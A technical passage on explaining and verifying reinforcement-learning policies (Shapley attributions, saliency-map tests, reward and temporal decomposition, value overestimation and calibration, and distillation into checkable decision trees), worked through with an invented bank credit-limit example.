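Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, apply this calculation to the probability of an action, as in the sum above, and also to the return that the policy achieves and the return that a value function predicts.

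Each input's contribution to the expected return is calculated by letting the policy act on partial information in the state under study and on full information everywhere else, then working out the resulting reward. Raising the limit on the invented account gives an expected return 20 higher than holding it, so every extra 0.1 in the probability of a raise adds 2. Assuming that the account never returns to exactly this state, credit use therefore contributes +5 and the missed payment −3. If the policy would raise the limit next month anyway, the gap is only 2, and the contributions shrink to +0.5 and −0.3. Credit use still influences the decision as much as before, but the decision now has little effect on profit.

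Explaining the prediction means treating the value function purely as a forecaster and finding which inputs change its forecast. These can differ from the inputs that contribute to the agent's return, as in noughts and crosses. When both sides play perfectly, every game is a draw, so the forecast is zero from every position and no square contributes to it. But if the opponent has two marks in a line and is about to complete it, the agent has to see those two marks to block the line, so they contribute most to the return.

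Several earlier papers applied SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, to value functions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) showed that the resulting Shapley values explain the value function's predictions, not the agent's behaviour or performance. A bank could use them to investigate why a profit forecast was wrong, but not to explain a refusal.

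Beechey and colleagues prove that each input's contributions to actions and predictions always average to zero over all accounts, provided the accounts appear as often as the policy meets them. Each contribution is a departure from the average, and the departures cancel out. This average therefore can't show a validator what drives the policy in general. Averaging the sizes of the contributions, ignoring their signs, would avoid the cancellation but lose the direction of each effect.

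### Filling in the unknown inputs

These calculations all involve estimating what the policy would do without some of its inputs, but a network always takes the full set, so the missing values have to be replaced. The simplest approach is to use values from other accounts chosen at random, but this can create impossible accounts. For example, if an account uses 5 per cent of its limit and is given another account's three-month rise of 60 percentage points, its usage three months ago would have been minus 55 per cent. The network still outputs a probability for this account, which is included in the average. SARFA can also create impossible inputs, and Puri and colleagues had to prevent it from removing the king.

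Beechey and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by averaging over states that the policy visits and that match the known inputs. But this can attribute part of a decision to an input that the network ignores. The earlier network refuses a raise to every account above 80 per cent credit use and ignores missed payments. Suppose that out of 1,000 accounts, 200 are above 80 per cent, 200 have a missed payment, and 185 have both. For one of those 185, the chance of a raise is 0.8 with nothing known, 0 once credit use is known, and 15/200, or 0.075, with only the missed payment known. The contributions come to −0.44 for credit use and −0.36 for the missed payment, so 45 per cent of the refusal is wrongly attributed to the missed payment. Random filling correctly gives −0.8 for credit use and 0 for the missed payment.

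Beechey and colleagues accept this property, partly because most trained networks use every available input to some degree. Random filling seems better for letters that must name the factors the bank actually considered, as long as the made-up accounts are plausible. A large gap between the two answers would at least be a sign that the bank's inputs are closely related and that it should investigate further.

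### When the exact sum is too large

The number of combinations doubles with each extra input, so 5 inputs have 32 combinations and 36 have about 69 billion. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train one network to estimate the output for any set of known inputs and a second to estimate the contributions. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 inputs and 53 states, they could compare the estimates with exact values, and the mean squared error fell below 0.01. That is not a strict standard for probabilities, because a mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which is two thirds of the missed payment's contribution in the credit example.

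Errors in the first network also made the second less accurate. Beechey and Şimşek found that they could replace the first network with single sampled states, which halved the training time and removed this source of error. In the largest game, with 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states, training converged reliably, but nobody could calculate the true values to check the result.

A bank would also have the problem that its records come from whatever policy it used before. When Beechey and Şimşek trained on data from earlier policies, reweighting the data reduced the error, but the results were still less accurate than those from the current policy's own data. Saulières notes that a linear model tree, one kind of surrogate, gives each input's influence directly. However, this is the input's influence on the surrogate rather than on the network.

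### Changing the game to test the maps

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through one side, so the ball bounces around behind the wall and scores quickly. Saliency maps tend to highlight the area around the tunnel, which suggests the agent has learned to aim at it.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers to check claims about agents' behaviour that relied on saliency maps. They found 46 such claims in 11 of the papers, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Some of the 46 were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

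Atrey and colleagues tested claims based on saliency maps using Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which the experimenter can set the position of every object. Toybox changes the game itself and then draws a normal screen, whereas blurring a patch changes only the picture. They restated each claim in a falsifiable form: a certain object is salient, so the agent has learned to recognise it, and this results in a certain behaviour. If the claim is right, the salience should follow the object when it moves. They trained agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, and repeated the tests with three kinds of saliency map.

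In Breakout, they moved the brick wall sideways and mirrored it, with and without moving the ball and paddle to match. The bright area did not reliably follow the tunnel. It faded when they shifted the wall left and grew stronger when they shifted it right.

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned less reward, with the size of the drop depending on how the score was altered, but the salience of the score stayed almost the same. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in salience ranged from 0.04 to 0.27.

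The last claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach the player, because the agent has learned to avoid them. When the researchers moved the enemies nearer or further away, the correlations between distance and salience were all between −0.07 and 0.04. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses, which then need separate tests.

These results are clearer evidence against the interpretations of the maps than against the maps themselves. The Breakout agent may have learned something about one part of the wall rather than about tunnels, in which case the map should have changed. In Amidar the score did affect the agent's play, as the map indicated, though the brightness was a poor guide to the size of the effect. The study covered only two games and one training algorithm, but its method would still suit a bank well. The bank could simulate a customer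 who pays off half the balance, rather than edit one number in the account's record, and let the trend and the default probability change accordingly. It could then check whether the policy responds as the attribution suggests.

### Reliability in recent work

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that systematic measurement can make saliency maps useful for more than exploration. It counts only two earlier studies that analysed policies' maps quantitatively and systematically. One, from 2021, found that agents' maps came to resemble where human players look, and that this resemblance accompanied better play. But resembling human gaze doesn't show that a map identifies what causes the agent's actions. Another limitation, according to Cheng and colleagues, is that such maps usually explain low-level features rather than high-level decisions.

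*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI models, points out that when a test perturbs the input, its result depends on how large the altered regions are and what replaces them. A policy's attribution scores could pass or fail such a test because of these choices.

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that the underlying problem is the lack of a known right answer to check attributions against. They rebuilt the Atari console in software so that every operation can be inspected and gradient-based attribution methods can run on it. Their version matches the reference emulator exactly on all 64 games they tried. They have shown that such methods can work on it, but have not yet graded any against the known mechanism. They also fully understand only the console, not a trained policy that plays on it.

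According to Maier and colleagues, Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in the case of the hint pixels. A bank could run a similar test with little effort. It would train a copy of its policy with an extra column that gives away the right action, then check whether the attribution method finds that column. Passing would be weak evidence that the method works in everyday use, because finding such a column is much easier than separating the effects of credit use and a missed payment.

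## Breaking a value estimate into rewards and expected events

An attribution score can show the invented bank that low credit use raised its estimate for an account to 120, but not what the 120 consists of, when it will arrive, or what the customer is likely to do in the meantime. Several methods recover this information, most by training the network to predict more than one number for each action.

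### One Q-function for each part of the reward

The invented bank's reward is income minus losses, and ordinary training combines the two before the network learns anything from them. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep them apart. They learn a separate Q-function for each part c of the reward, and the policy picks the action with the largest sum:

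Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

To explain a choice between two actions, they subtract one set of values from the other. For the invented account, this gives:

| Part | Hold for ever | Raise once, then hold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 130 | 200 | +70 |
| Losses | −30 | −80 | −50 |
| Total | 100 | 120 | +20 |

Such a list becomes hard to read when it has ten or more parts, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation. Its first half is the smallest set of advantages whose total exceeds that of all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages total 50 and income contributes 70, so income alone is a sufficient reason to raise.

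Suppose the bank splits the same totals more finely, into interest (+40), card fees (+20), late fees (+10), defaults (−42) and collection costs (−8). Interest alone no longer covers the 50 in disadvantages, but interest and card fees together do, with 60. The second half of the explanation is the smallest set of disadvantages that makes every reason in the first half necessary. Defaults are enough, because their 42 exceeds the 40 from interest. The short explanation is therefore that interest and card fees outweigh defaults. It leaves out late fees, and a validator may well want to know that the policy profits from them, so the full list is the better record to keep.

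The designers of a simulated moon landing had added "shaping" rewards, extra points that guide learning, for example for getting closer to the landing pad. Using this method, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that these points governed almost every decision, even near the ground, where the penalty for crashing should have mattered most. Bousoulas and Grassitelli named hand-adjusted rewards as one obstacle to validating credit policies. A bank could use the same breakdown to see how much its own adjustments influence each choice.

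*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to actor-critic methods, in which a value network (the critic) guides the training of a separate policy network. The parts then explain the critic's estimates, but the policy network may not follow those estimates exactly. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model rewrites the code of a reward function to return the parts separately. A bank using this system should check that the parts add up to the original reward.

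### What has to hold for the parts to add up

The parts add up to the Q-function behind the policy only if the rewards themselves add up at every step, every part uses the same discount factor, and every part assumes the same future actions. The last condition is the easiest to break. Juozapaitis and colleagues meet it by first finding the next action a⁺ with the largest *total* value, then moving each part towards the same kind of target:

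r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺)

When the values are stored in a table, each part provably converges to its correct value under the best policy. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but their errors fell almost to zero in a small grid world where the exact answers could be calculated.

An older method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture, trains the parts separately, so each part's estimate is based on the future actions that would be best for that part alone. Suppose the invented bank trains its policy this way, and that a raised limit stays raised. If the bank holds this month, the income part predicts 13 + 0.9 × 200 = 193, based on a raise next month, while the losses part predicts −30, based on the limit never being raised. The total for holding is 163, compared with 120 for raising, so the policy holds this month and, for the same reason, every month after. The account is worth 100 under this policy,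 because the bank never collects the extra income included in the estimate of 163.

Similarly, the agent in the grid world stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall, because one part of its value estimate included expected future gold from elsewhere and another part included expected future collection of the treasure.

Even correct parts depend on what the policy does next, as the total does. If the policy would raise next month anyway, holding now is worth 193 in income and −75 in losses, so the differences between raising and holding shrink from +70 to +7 in income and from −50 to −5 in losses.

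Separate parts also make it easy to check whether each prediction has a possible sign. In the moon-landing task, the separately trained network predicted large positive values for penalties, which can never be positive. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimiser, the routine that adjusts the network's weights, which produced small positive values early on that later updates amplified. In a bank's policy, a positive prediction for losses would similarly indicate a fault, and the total could hide it.

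### When the rewards arrive

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) splits the value by time instead. For each action, the network outputs the expected discounted reward at each of the next N steps, and one number for all reward after that. These N + 1 numbers add up to the ordinary Q-value.

In one example, a drone chooses between two paths, with a discount factor of 0.95. One path leads to a treasure chest worth 4 points, the other to four coins worth 1 point each. The Q-values are close, at 3.26 for the chest and 3.52 for the coins, but the discounted rewards predicted for each time step are quite different: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26 for the chest and 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 for the coins.

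During training, the target for the first number is the reward just received. The target for each later number is the number one place earlier in the next state's prediction, discounted once more. Towers and colleagues tried training only the sum of the numbers, but the network did not learn the right timing, which makes sense because many different sequences have the same total.

They retrained existing Atari agents in this way with little or no loss of skill. In one set of runs, the new agents scored 399 in Breakout (the originals scored 387), 1,444 in Space Invaders (1,324) and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man (2,433). Training ran about 10 per cent slower.

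In Seaquest, a submarine game, they compared firing now with waiting. Firing brought a reward sooner, waiting brought it slightly later, and after that the two predictions were the same. For the bank, the timing shows whether an explanation compares a raise now with no raise at all or only with a raise next month:

| Gain from raising now, discounted | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Later | Total |
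|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with never raising | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 14.6 | 20 |
| Compared with raising next month | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* combines the two kinds of breakdown, so a bank could see income and losses separately for each month. The method also predicts the probability of events, such as a missed payment in month six, for both the chosen action and the alternatives. It can learn these predictions for a policy that is already trained. A credit officer can compare these probabilities with their own experience, and the bank can check them after six months.

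The explanation has to stop at some horizon H. If rewards always lie between −1 and 1, it leaves out at most γᴴ/(1 − γ) of the value. If the invented account never gains or loses more than 20 in a month, a 12-month explanation could leave out up to 56 of the value, and a 36-month one up to 4.5.

### Which future the number stands for

Explanations can also describe the situations likely to follow an action. Among the papers that explain an action by its expected outcomes, Saulières counts 16 that predict future states and 10 that predict rewards.

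Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that nobody can work out the expected states from a Q-value alone. They prove this with a small maze in which two routes both end in a reward of 2. The value at the start is 2 whichever route the agent has learned to take, so nobody can infer the route from the value. Similarly, the invented account's 120 could describe either of two situations that a risk officer would want to tell apart. The account could bring in a steady 12 a month, or it could have a three-in-four chance of bringing in 20 a month for ever, worth 200, and a one-in-four chance of an immediate default that costs 120.

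Their solution is to learn a "belief map" H alongside Q. For each state and action, the map holds the expected number of future visits to every other state and action, with later visits discounted. It follows the same kind of update as Q:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + η[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

Here 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and zeros elsewhere, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. If H and Q both start at zero, multiplying each entry of H by the reward for that state and action and adding the results gives exactly Q. Suppose the map for the invented account shows 8 discounted months in good standing, earning 17 each, and 2 in arrears, costing 8 each. The value is 8 × 17 − 2 × 8 = 120.

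Yau and colleagues conclude that no explanation of this kind can be added after training, which is true if only the Q-values are available. A bank that still has the policy can run it in a simulator or train a second network to predict its outcomes. Yau and colleagues reply that a simulation shows what the policy will do, while their map shows the future that training built into the estimate. They trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past games, and it stopped drawing cards too early. Its map showed that it overestimated the chance of going over 21, which explained the early stops. A simulation would have shown only the true chance, so a validator could learn most by comparing the map with the simulation.

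The exact match with Q holds for tables but not for deep networks. The map also grows quickly. Dividing each of the Advanzia policy's five inputs into ten bands would give 100,000 states, and with ten actions each map would have a million entries. Yau and colleagues suggest building the map from named concepts instead.

### Looking ahead with a simulator

SPOT, the method in Gozlan and Goldman's *SPOTting the Future* (2026), leaves the trained network unchanged. It draws 100 actions from the policy at the current state and groups identical ones. It then uses a simulator to find the state that follows each distinct action, and repeats the process from there. This builds a tree of possible futures, three steps deep in their experiment. SPOT then compares the most likely path with the one that starts from the second most likely action. It uses trends in rewards, value estimates and queue lengths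 to label the policy's choice TRUST, WATCH or INTERVENE.

They tested it on simulated traffic lights at a single junction, where the policy chose among four signal phases every five seconds. Ten minutes into the run, they blocked a lane with a stationary vehicle, too far back for the sensors to detect the queue. Soon afterwards, the policy strongly favoured the current phase, but SPOT recommended intervening and switching to another. At a later decision, SPOT recommended trusting the policy. A SHAP explanation of the first decision listed the inputs behind it but did not indicate that problems were coming.

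This is weak evidence, since Gozlan and Goldman describe only two decisions and leave user studies for later. The comparison with SHAP also favors SPOT, because the simulator that generated the futures included the blocked lane. At a real junction, the simulator would include the blockage only if somebody had already reported it.

Another problem for a bank would be that SPOT simulates only one outcome per action. If 4 per cent of customers default after a raise, most trees would contain no default, so the bank would need to simulate many customers for each action. SPOT instead draws 100 actions at each point, even though a policy network already outputs the probability of each one.

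### Why value estimates tend to be too high

All these breakdowns, except a simulated one, describe the estimate, which may be wrong. In the earlier example, where losses on the invented account double after a year, the network still predicts 200 in income and 80 in losses. The true losses are worth about 103, so the account is worth only about 97. The explanation describes the network's estimate correctly, but the bank still makes the wrong decision.

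Training can also introduce errors of its own, and they tend to be in the bank's favour on paper. In Q-learning, the target for each update includes the highest estimated value among the next actions. Suppose three actions are all worth exactly 100, but each estimate is off by a random amount of up to 10 in either direction. The errors average zero, yet the highest of the three estimates is usually one that is too high. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, show that with m actions and independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, the average excess is:

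ε(m − 1)/(m + 1)

The excess is 5 for three actions and would be 8.2 for the ten actions of the Advanzia policies. Each inflated value then becomes part of the target for the state before it. If the errors stayed that large every month, an excess of 5 would build up to 45 at a discount factor of 0.9, and the network's estimate of the account's value would be about 145.

The researchers compared the value estimates of DQN, a standard deep version of Q-learning, with the discounted rewards its policies collected. The estimates were too high in all 49 Atari games they tested. They then changed the training target so that one copy of the network chose the next action and an older copy estimated that action's value. This version, Double DQN, had smaller errors and a median score of 114.7, compared with 93.5 for DQN, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human tester.

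Double DQN still overestimates values. One of its two networks is an earlier copy of the other, so their errors are similar. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN overestimated in 56 of 57 games. Their method, which trains two Q-functions that evaluate each other's choices, reduced the overestimation in 42 of the games.

More accurate values don't always produce a better policy. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave the two Q-functions entirely separate networks, overestimation fell much further, sometimes turning into underestimation, but the agents played slightly worse than those with shared layers. Inaccurate values also don't always make a policy worse. If every action's value is 20 too high, the actions keep the same order and the policy makes the same choices. A bank could therefore have a good policy with a poor profit forecast, so it should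 test the two separately.

### Comparing predictions with results

The bank can test a forecast directly by comparing predicted with realised returns. A single account is weak evidence, since a customer may default through bad luck, so the bank should group accounts with similar predictions and compare averages. The predicted and realised returns should also cover the same period. After 24 months, an account that earns a steady 12 a month has brought in only 110 of its predicted discounted return of 120. The breakdown by time gives the prediction for those 24 months.

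If losses double after the first year, the test on 1,000 accounts like the invented one would give these averages:

| Discounted result per account | Predicted | Realised |
|---|---|---|
| Net, first 12 months | 86 | 86 |
| Net, first 24 months | 110 | 94 |
| Income, first 24 months | 184 | 184 |
| Losses, first 24 months | 74 | 90 |

The forecast looks perfect after one year but is clearly too high after two, and the separate figures for income and losses show where the error is. Reward decomposition is valuable to a validator mainly because it splits one forecast into several, each of which can be wrong independently of the others.

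The measured overestimate depends on which cases are included. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) applies the same test to real robots and reports that an existing method overestimated by 0.019 to 0.114 on five tasks. These figures come only from successful attempts in which a person intervened, which earn more than the robot would on its own, so the true overestimate is probably larger. A bank that excluded accounts closed after a default would make the same mistake on a larger scale.

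*Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) proposes a test that needs only one step of data, which avoids the two-year wait for an answer. The test groups states by predicted value and checks whether the average of r + γV(s′) in each group matches the prediction. Van der Laan and Kallus call this a minimal requirement, and inaccurate estimates can still pass it. The invented account would pass for the whole first year, until its losses doubled. A group can also pass if half its accounts are overvalued and the other half undervalued by the same amount.

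According to a bound that van der Laan and Kallus prove, even a small calibration error can become up to 1/(1 − γ) times larger in the value, even if the mix of accounts stays stable. At a discount factor of 0.9, an average error of 1 a month could mean an error of 10 in the value.

They also offer a repair that replaces each prediction with a corrected one for its group. On a simulated robot task, it cut the calibration error by a little over a fifth but hardly changed the values' overall accuracy. The repair can correct a scale that is too high, but it can't separate good accounts from bad ones that have the same prediction. If the bank applied it only to the total, the decomposition would also no longer add up, because a corrected value of 97 doesn't equal 200 minus 80. The bank would do better to correct income and losses separately.

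These comparisons are easiest for actions the bank has taken, but the explanation for a raise also depends on the 100 predicted for holding. To check that number, the bank needs similar accounts whose limits it held, or an estimate made from data recorded under a different policy.

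## Copying a policy into a tree or a program

Engineers can train a surrogate to copy all of a network's decisions and then read the surrogate from start to finish, instead of explaining the decisions one at a time. Researchers call this distillation. The surrogate is usually a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests ending in an action, but it can also be a formula or a short program. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for a readable program that drove as much like the network as possible. Some of the programs drove more smoothly than the network and adapted more easily to new settings.

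### How copying errors build up

To copy a policy into a tree, engineers run the trained policy, record each state and the action the policy chose, and fit the tree to these pairs. The fitting routine splits the states using the input and threshold that best separate the actions, such as whether credit use is above or below 80 per cent, and then splits each resulting group in the same way.

A tree that is nearly always right on the recorded accounts can still do badly once it makes the decisions itself, because a policy's actions affect which states come next. Suppose the invented bank's network never raises a limit above $6,000, so the recordings contain no accounts with higher limits. If the tree mistakenly raises a limit to $6,500, it has no examples of what the network would do there. It applies whatever rule it learned for smaller limits, which may be to raise the limit again.

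A method called DAgger addresses this by running the copy, labelling every state it reaches with the action the network would have chosen, and adding these examples to the training data. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) builds on DAgger with VIPER, which repeats the cycle of running, relabelling and refitting many times (80 in one experiment) and keeps the best tree.

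VIPER also concentrates on the states where a mistake could cost most. Before fitting each tree, it resamples the data, drawing each state with a probability proportional to this weight:

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the value of following the network, and the second term is the value of the worst available action. If raising the limit on an account is worth 120, holding it is worth 100 and cutting it is worth 80, the weight is 120 − 80 = 40. An account with values of 51, 50 and 49 has a weight of 2, so VIPER draws it one twentieth as often.

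The formula assumes the tree will make the worst possible mistake, which may not be the most likely one. An account with values of 120 for raising, 119 for holding and 20 for cutting gets a weight of 100, even if the tree would only ever confuse raising with holding, which loses only 1. VIPER also needs action values. If the bank has deleted its value function, VIPER can use the logarithms of the policy's action probabilities instead, but these measure how likely the network is to choose each action, not how much money is at stake.

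Bastani and colleagues prove that weighting improves the worst-case bound on lost reward when a single wrong action can eliminate all later reward. Their bound grows linearly with the number of steps if the copy is accurate in the states where such a mistake is possible, while DAgger's grows quadratically. The guarantee doesn't strictly cover decision trees, for which VIPER is a heuristic.

In Pong, with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as inputs, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes, counting both tests and end points, that achieved a perfect score of 21. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. VIPER needed just 127 nodes to score 20, so most of the larger tree's nodes served only to raise the score from 20 to 21. Researchers still use VIPER as a baseline, including for policies based on prototypes.

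### Training the tree directly

Another way to avoid copying errors is to train the tree directly. This is difficult because neural-network training works by small adjustments, and moving a tree's threshold slightly usually changes none of its decisions, so the training algorithm has no indication of which way to move it. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduces SYMPOL, which treats the tree's tests as gradual when calculating the adjustments but keeps them strictly yes-or-no when the tree acts, so engineers read exactly the tree they trained.

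Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with a network and with trees copied from it by a simplified version of VIPER. Higher scores are better:

| Task | Network | SYMPOL tree | Copied tree (up to 8 tests deep) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 500 | 476 |
| Driving a car out of a valley | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | −191 | −323 | −854 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 241 | −57 | −150 |

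SYMPOL's trees were also smaller, averaging about 50 nodes, compared with 292 for these copies. Training a tree directly removes the gap between the trained policy and the readable one, but SYMPOL's tree still scored far below the network on the spacecraft task. SYMPOL also uses a neural network as its value function, so a bank that wanted profit forecasts from it would still have to validate a network.

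Marton and colleagues trained one tree to control an agent that had to cross a small grid, avoid lava and reach a goal that was always in the same corner. The agent succeeded every time, but reading the tree showed that it had only learned to follow the wall and not step into lava. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They retrained it with random positions, and the new tree showed that it now looked for the goal. Neural networks had the same fault, but to find it in them, someone would have had to think of moving the goal.

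### What recent copies lose

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied ten published policies into trees with up to 1,024 leaves, or end points. Most of the trees scored about as well as their networks, but in a simulated running task the tree scored 5,023 and the network 8,898. They then removed the least-visited branches, rerunning the tree each time to check that its reward had not fallen too far. The pole-balancing tree shrank to six leaves with no loss of reward. Such pruning could be risky for a bank, because a branch for customers who have missed two payments would rarely be used, and removing it might barely change the average reward.

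*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) copied policies without relabelling, using states from 1,000 runs of each policy. In two Atari games, trees earned at least 98 per cent of the reward of the networks that had learned to vary their actions. On the spacecraft task, a tree agreed with one DQN policy on 78 per cent of states but earned only 45.6 per cent of its reward. Logistic regression, which calculates a weighted sum for each action, agreed with the policy on only 73 per cent of states but earned 198.4 per cent of its reward. The regression was much better at landing than the network, so it was a poor guide to what the network does.

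Relabelling also requires access to the original policy, which a bank may no longer have. In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) make a linear copy from a fixed set of recordings, which must include the value of every action. Their method rewards the copy for choosing high-advantage actions and penalises it for departing from the original's probabilities. When they applied it to a trading policy, the copy reduced to one rule: buy when more volume is waiting to buy than to sell at the best prices, and sell short in the opposite case. The rule was profitable in a test without transaction costs. The method makes the copy less likely to make mistakes that greatly reduce the return, but the recordings still contain no examples from states that only the copy would reach.

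A tree can also behave differently from the policy it copies while scoring almost as well. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a tree that kept a pole upright by switching rapidly between a few levels of force, whereas the original network had adjusted the force smoothly. Similarly, a tree that sets credit limits could raise a customer's limit one month and cut it the next if their credit use hovers around a threshold.

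### Checking a rule for every possible account

Suppose the invented bank wants to be certain that its policy never raises a limit after two missed payments. Testing the policy on past accounts can't establish this, because the next account may be unlike any of them. With a tree, the bank can check every leaf that ends in a raise. Here is an invented tree with four leaves:

| Credit use | Missed payments | Default probability | Action |
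|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 80% | 0 or 1 | Any | Raise |
| Up to 80% | 2 or more | Below 3% | Raise |
| Up to 80% | 2 or more | 3% or more | Hold |
| Above 80% | Any | Any | Hold |

The second leaf breaks the rule. People who miss two payments rarely have a default probability below 3 per cent, so the bank's records might contain no such customer, in which case a test on those records would have found nothing wrong. Changing that leaf to "hold" fixes the problem, and the four rows then prove that the tree follows the rule. A computer can check thousands of leaves in the same way.

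Rules about what happens over many steps are harder to prove, because the checker also needs an exact model of how the environment responds. Bastani and colleagues checked such a rule for a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. Their 31-node tree had played perfectly in 50 test games, but the checker found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle could miss the ball. They added one test at the top of the tree and then proved that the changed tree never loses. Each check took about five seconds.

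König, Marton and colleagues (2026) show in *VESPA* that ordinary testing can miss rare failures. They could not prove any of six pole-balancing trees safe for 200 steps, although all six, three from VIPER and three from SYMPOL, had nearly perfect scores. One tree failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting positions, so a test of 1,000 runs would have about a one in 8,000 chance of finding a failure.

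They then retrained, starting half the practice runs from the situations that had led to the failures. On the valley task, this produced a provably successful tree in 53 of 60 attempts, compared with 46 when all practice runs had ordinary starts. On the pole task, the average number of steps they could prove safe rose from 64 to at least 93, but the average score fell from 496 to 423.

Such a proof holds for one policy, one model of the environment and a limited number of steps. Physicists have equations for the motion of a pole on a cart, but nobody has equations that describe how cardholders behave. A bank could prove that a tree never raises a limit after two missed payments, since this depends only on the tree. A proof that the tree never pushes customers into arrears would be only as reliable as the bank's simulator of customer behaviour.

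Checkers for neural networks exist too. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues tested how far the inputs could move before a Pong policy changed its action. Each check took under three seconds for the tree. For a network, four checks took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes, and a fifth was unfinished after an hour. Tools have improved since then. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that checks of a single decision are now the most mature kind, although in the worst case the time still grows exponentially with the size of the network. Checks over many steps remain much harder. A credit-limit network with a handful of inputs is small, so the bank may well be able to check the missed-payments rule on the network itself.

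### A proof about the copy is not a proof about the original

If the bank proves the rule for a tree but continues to use the network, the proof does not cover the decisions its customers receive. Bastani and colleagues found a flaw in their Pong tree that the original network did not have, and they note that they could not tell whether the network had other flaws. A network can also have a fault that its copy lacks. For example, if 2 per cent of the bank's accounts have two missed payments, a tree could agree with the network on 98 per cent of all accounts and still disagree on every account with two missed payments.

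Agreement also wears away over time. If the tree and the network agree on 98 per cent of accounts each month, and the disagreements are independent, the share of accounts that both would treat identically for a whole year is:

0.98¹² ≈ 0.78

About 43,000 of 200,000 accounts would receive at least one different decision. The share treated identically would be 98 per cent if the disagreements always fell on the same accounts, and 76 per cent if they fell on different accounts every month. These figures all assume that agreement stays at 98 per cent, which is optimistic once a different limit has changed how a customer borrows.

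Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, tried to carry results from trees over to networks that steer simulated drones. Their trees agreed with the networks on 97.9 per cent of decisions, and a checker put the probability of a collision within 200 steps at 0.3 per cent. In the worst case, every disagreement could cause a collision, so the bound for the networks is:

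0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2

A probability can't exceed 1, so this bound is useless. Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the networks and found collisions in 0.2 per cent of runs. This is good evidence that the networks are safe in the simulated conditions, but it doesn't come from the proof. Other results matched less closely. The networks captured all their targets in 48.2 per cent of runs, compared with the checker's figure of 43.8 per cent for the trees. The disagreements were also not independent, since 68 per cent occurred where several drones were close enough to communicate.

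For the bank, the worst-case bound over a year is 12 × 0.02 = 0.24. Even if the tree provably never raises a limit after two missed payments, the network might still do so on up to 24 per cent of accounts.

The simplest solution is to use the tree for the actual decisions, if it earns nearly as much as the network. The proof then covers the decisions customers receive, and the tests on the path to each decision show which factors the bank actually considered. If the network earns much more, the bank can keep it and add a separate check, called a shield, that blocks any raise after two missed payments. This guarantees the rule without copying the policy into a tree. But the network's value estimates may then be too high, because they can include profits from raises that the shield will block. The tree would still be useful as a simple benchmark for the network.

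### When a tree stops being readable

A large tree can explain single decisions without explaining the whole policy. An evenly balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, for example, reaches any leaf in ten tests. Anyone can follow those ten tests for one customer, but hardly anyone could read the whole tree and describe what it does. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly notes that software can always extract the rules behind an action from a deep VIPER tree, but people cannot work through the tree themselves. Farooq and Iqbal, whose trees have about 1,800 tests each, suggest that auditors read only extracts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions.

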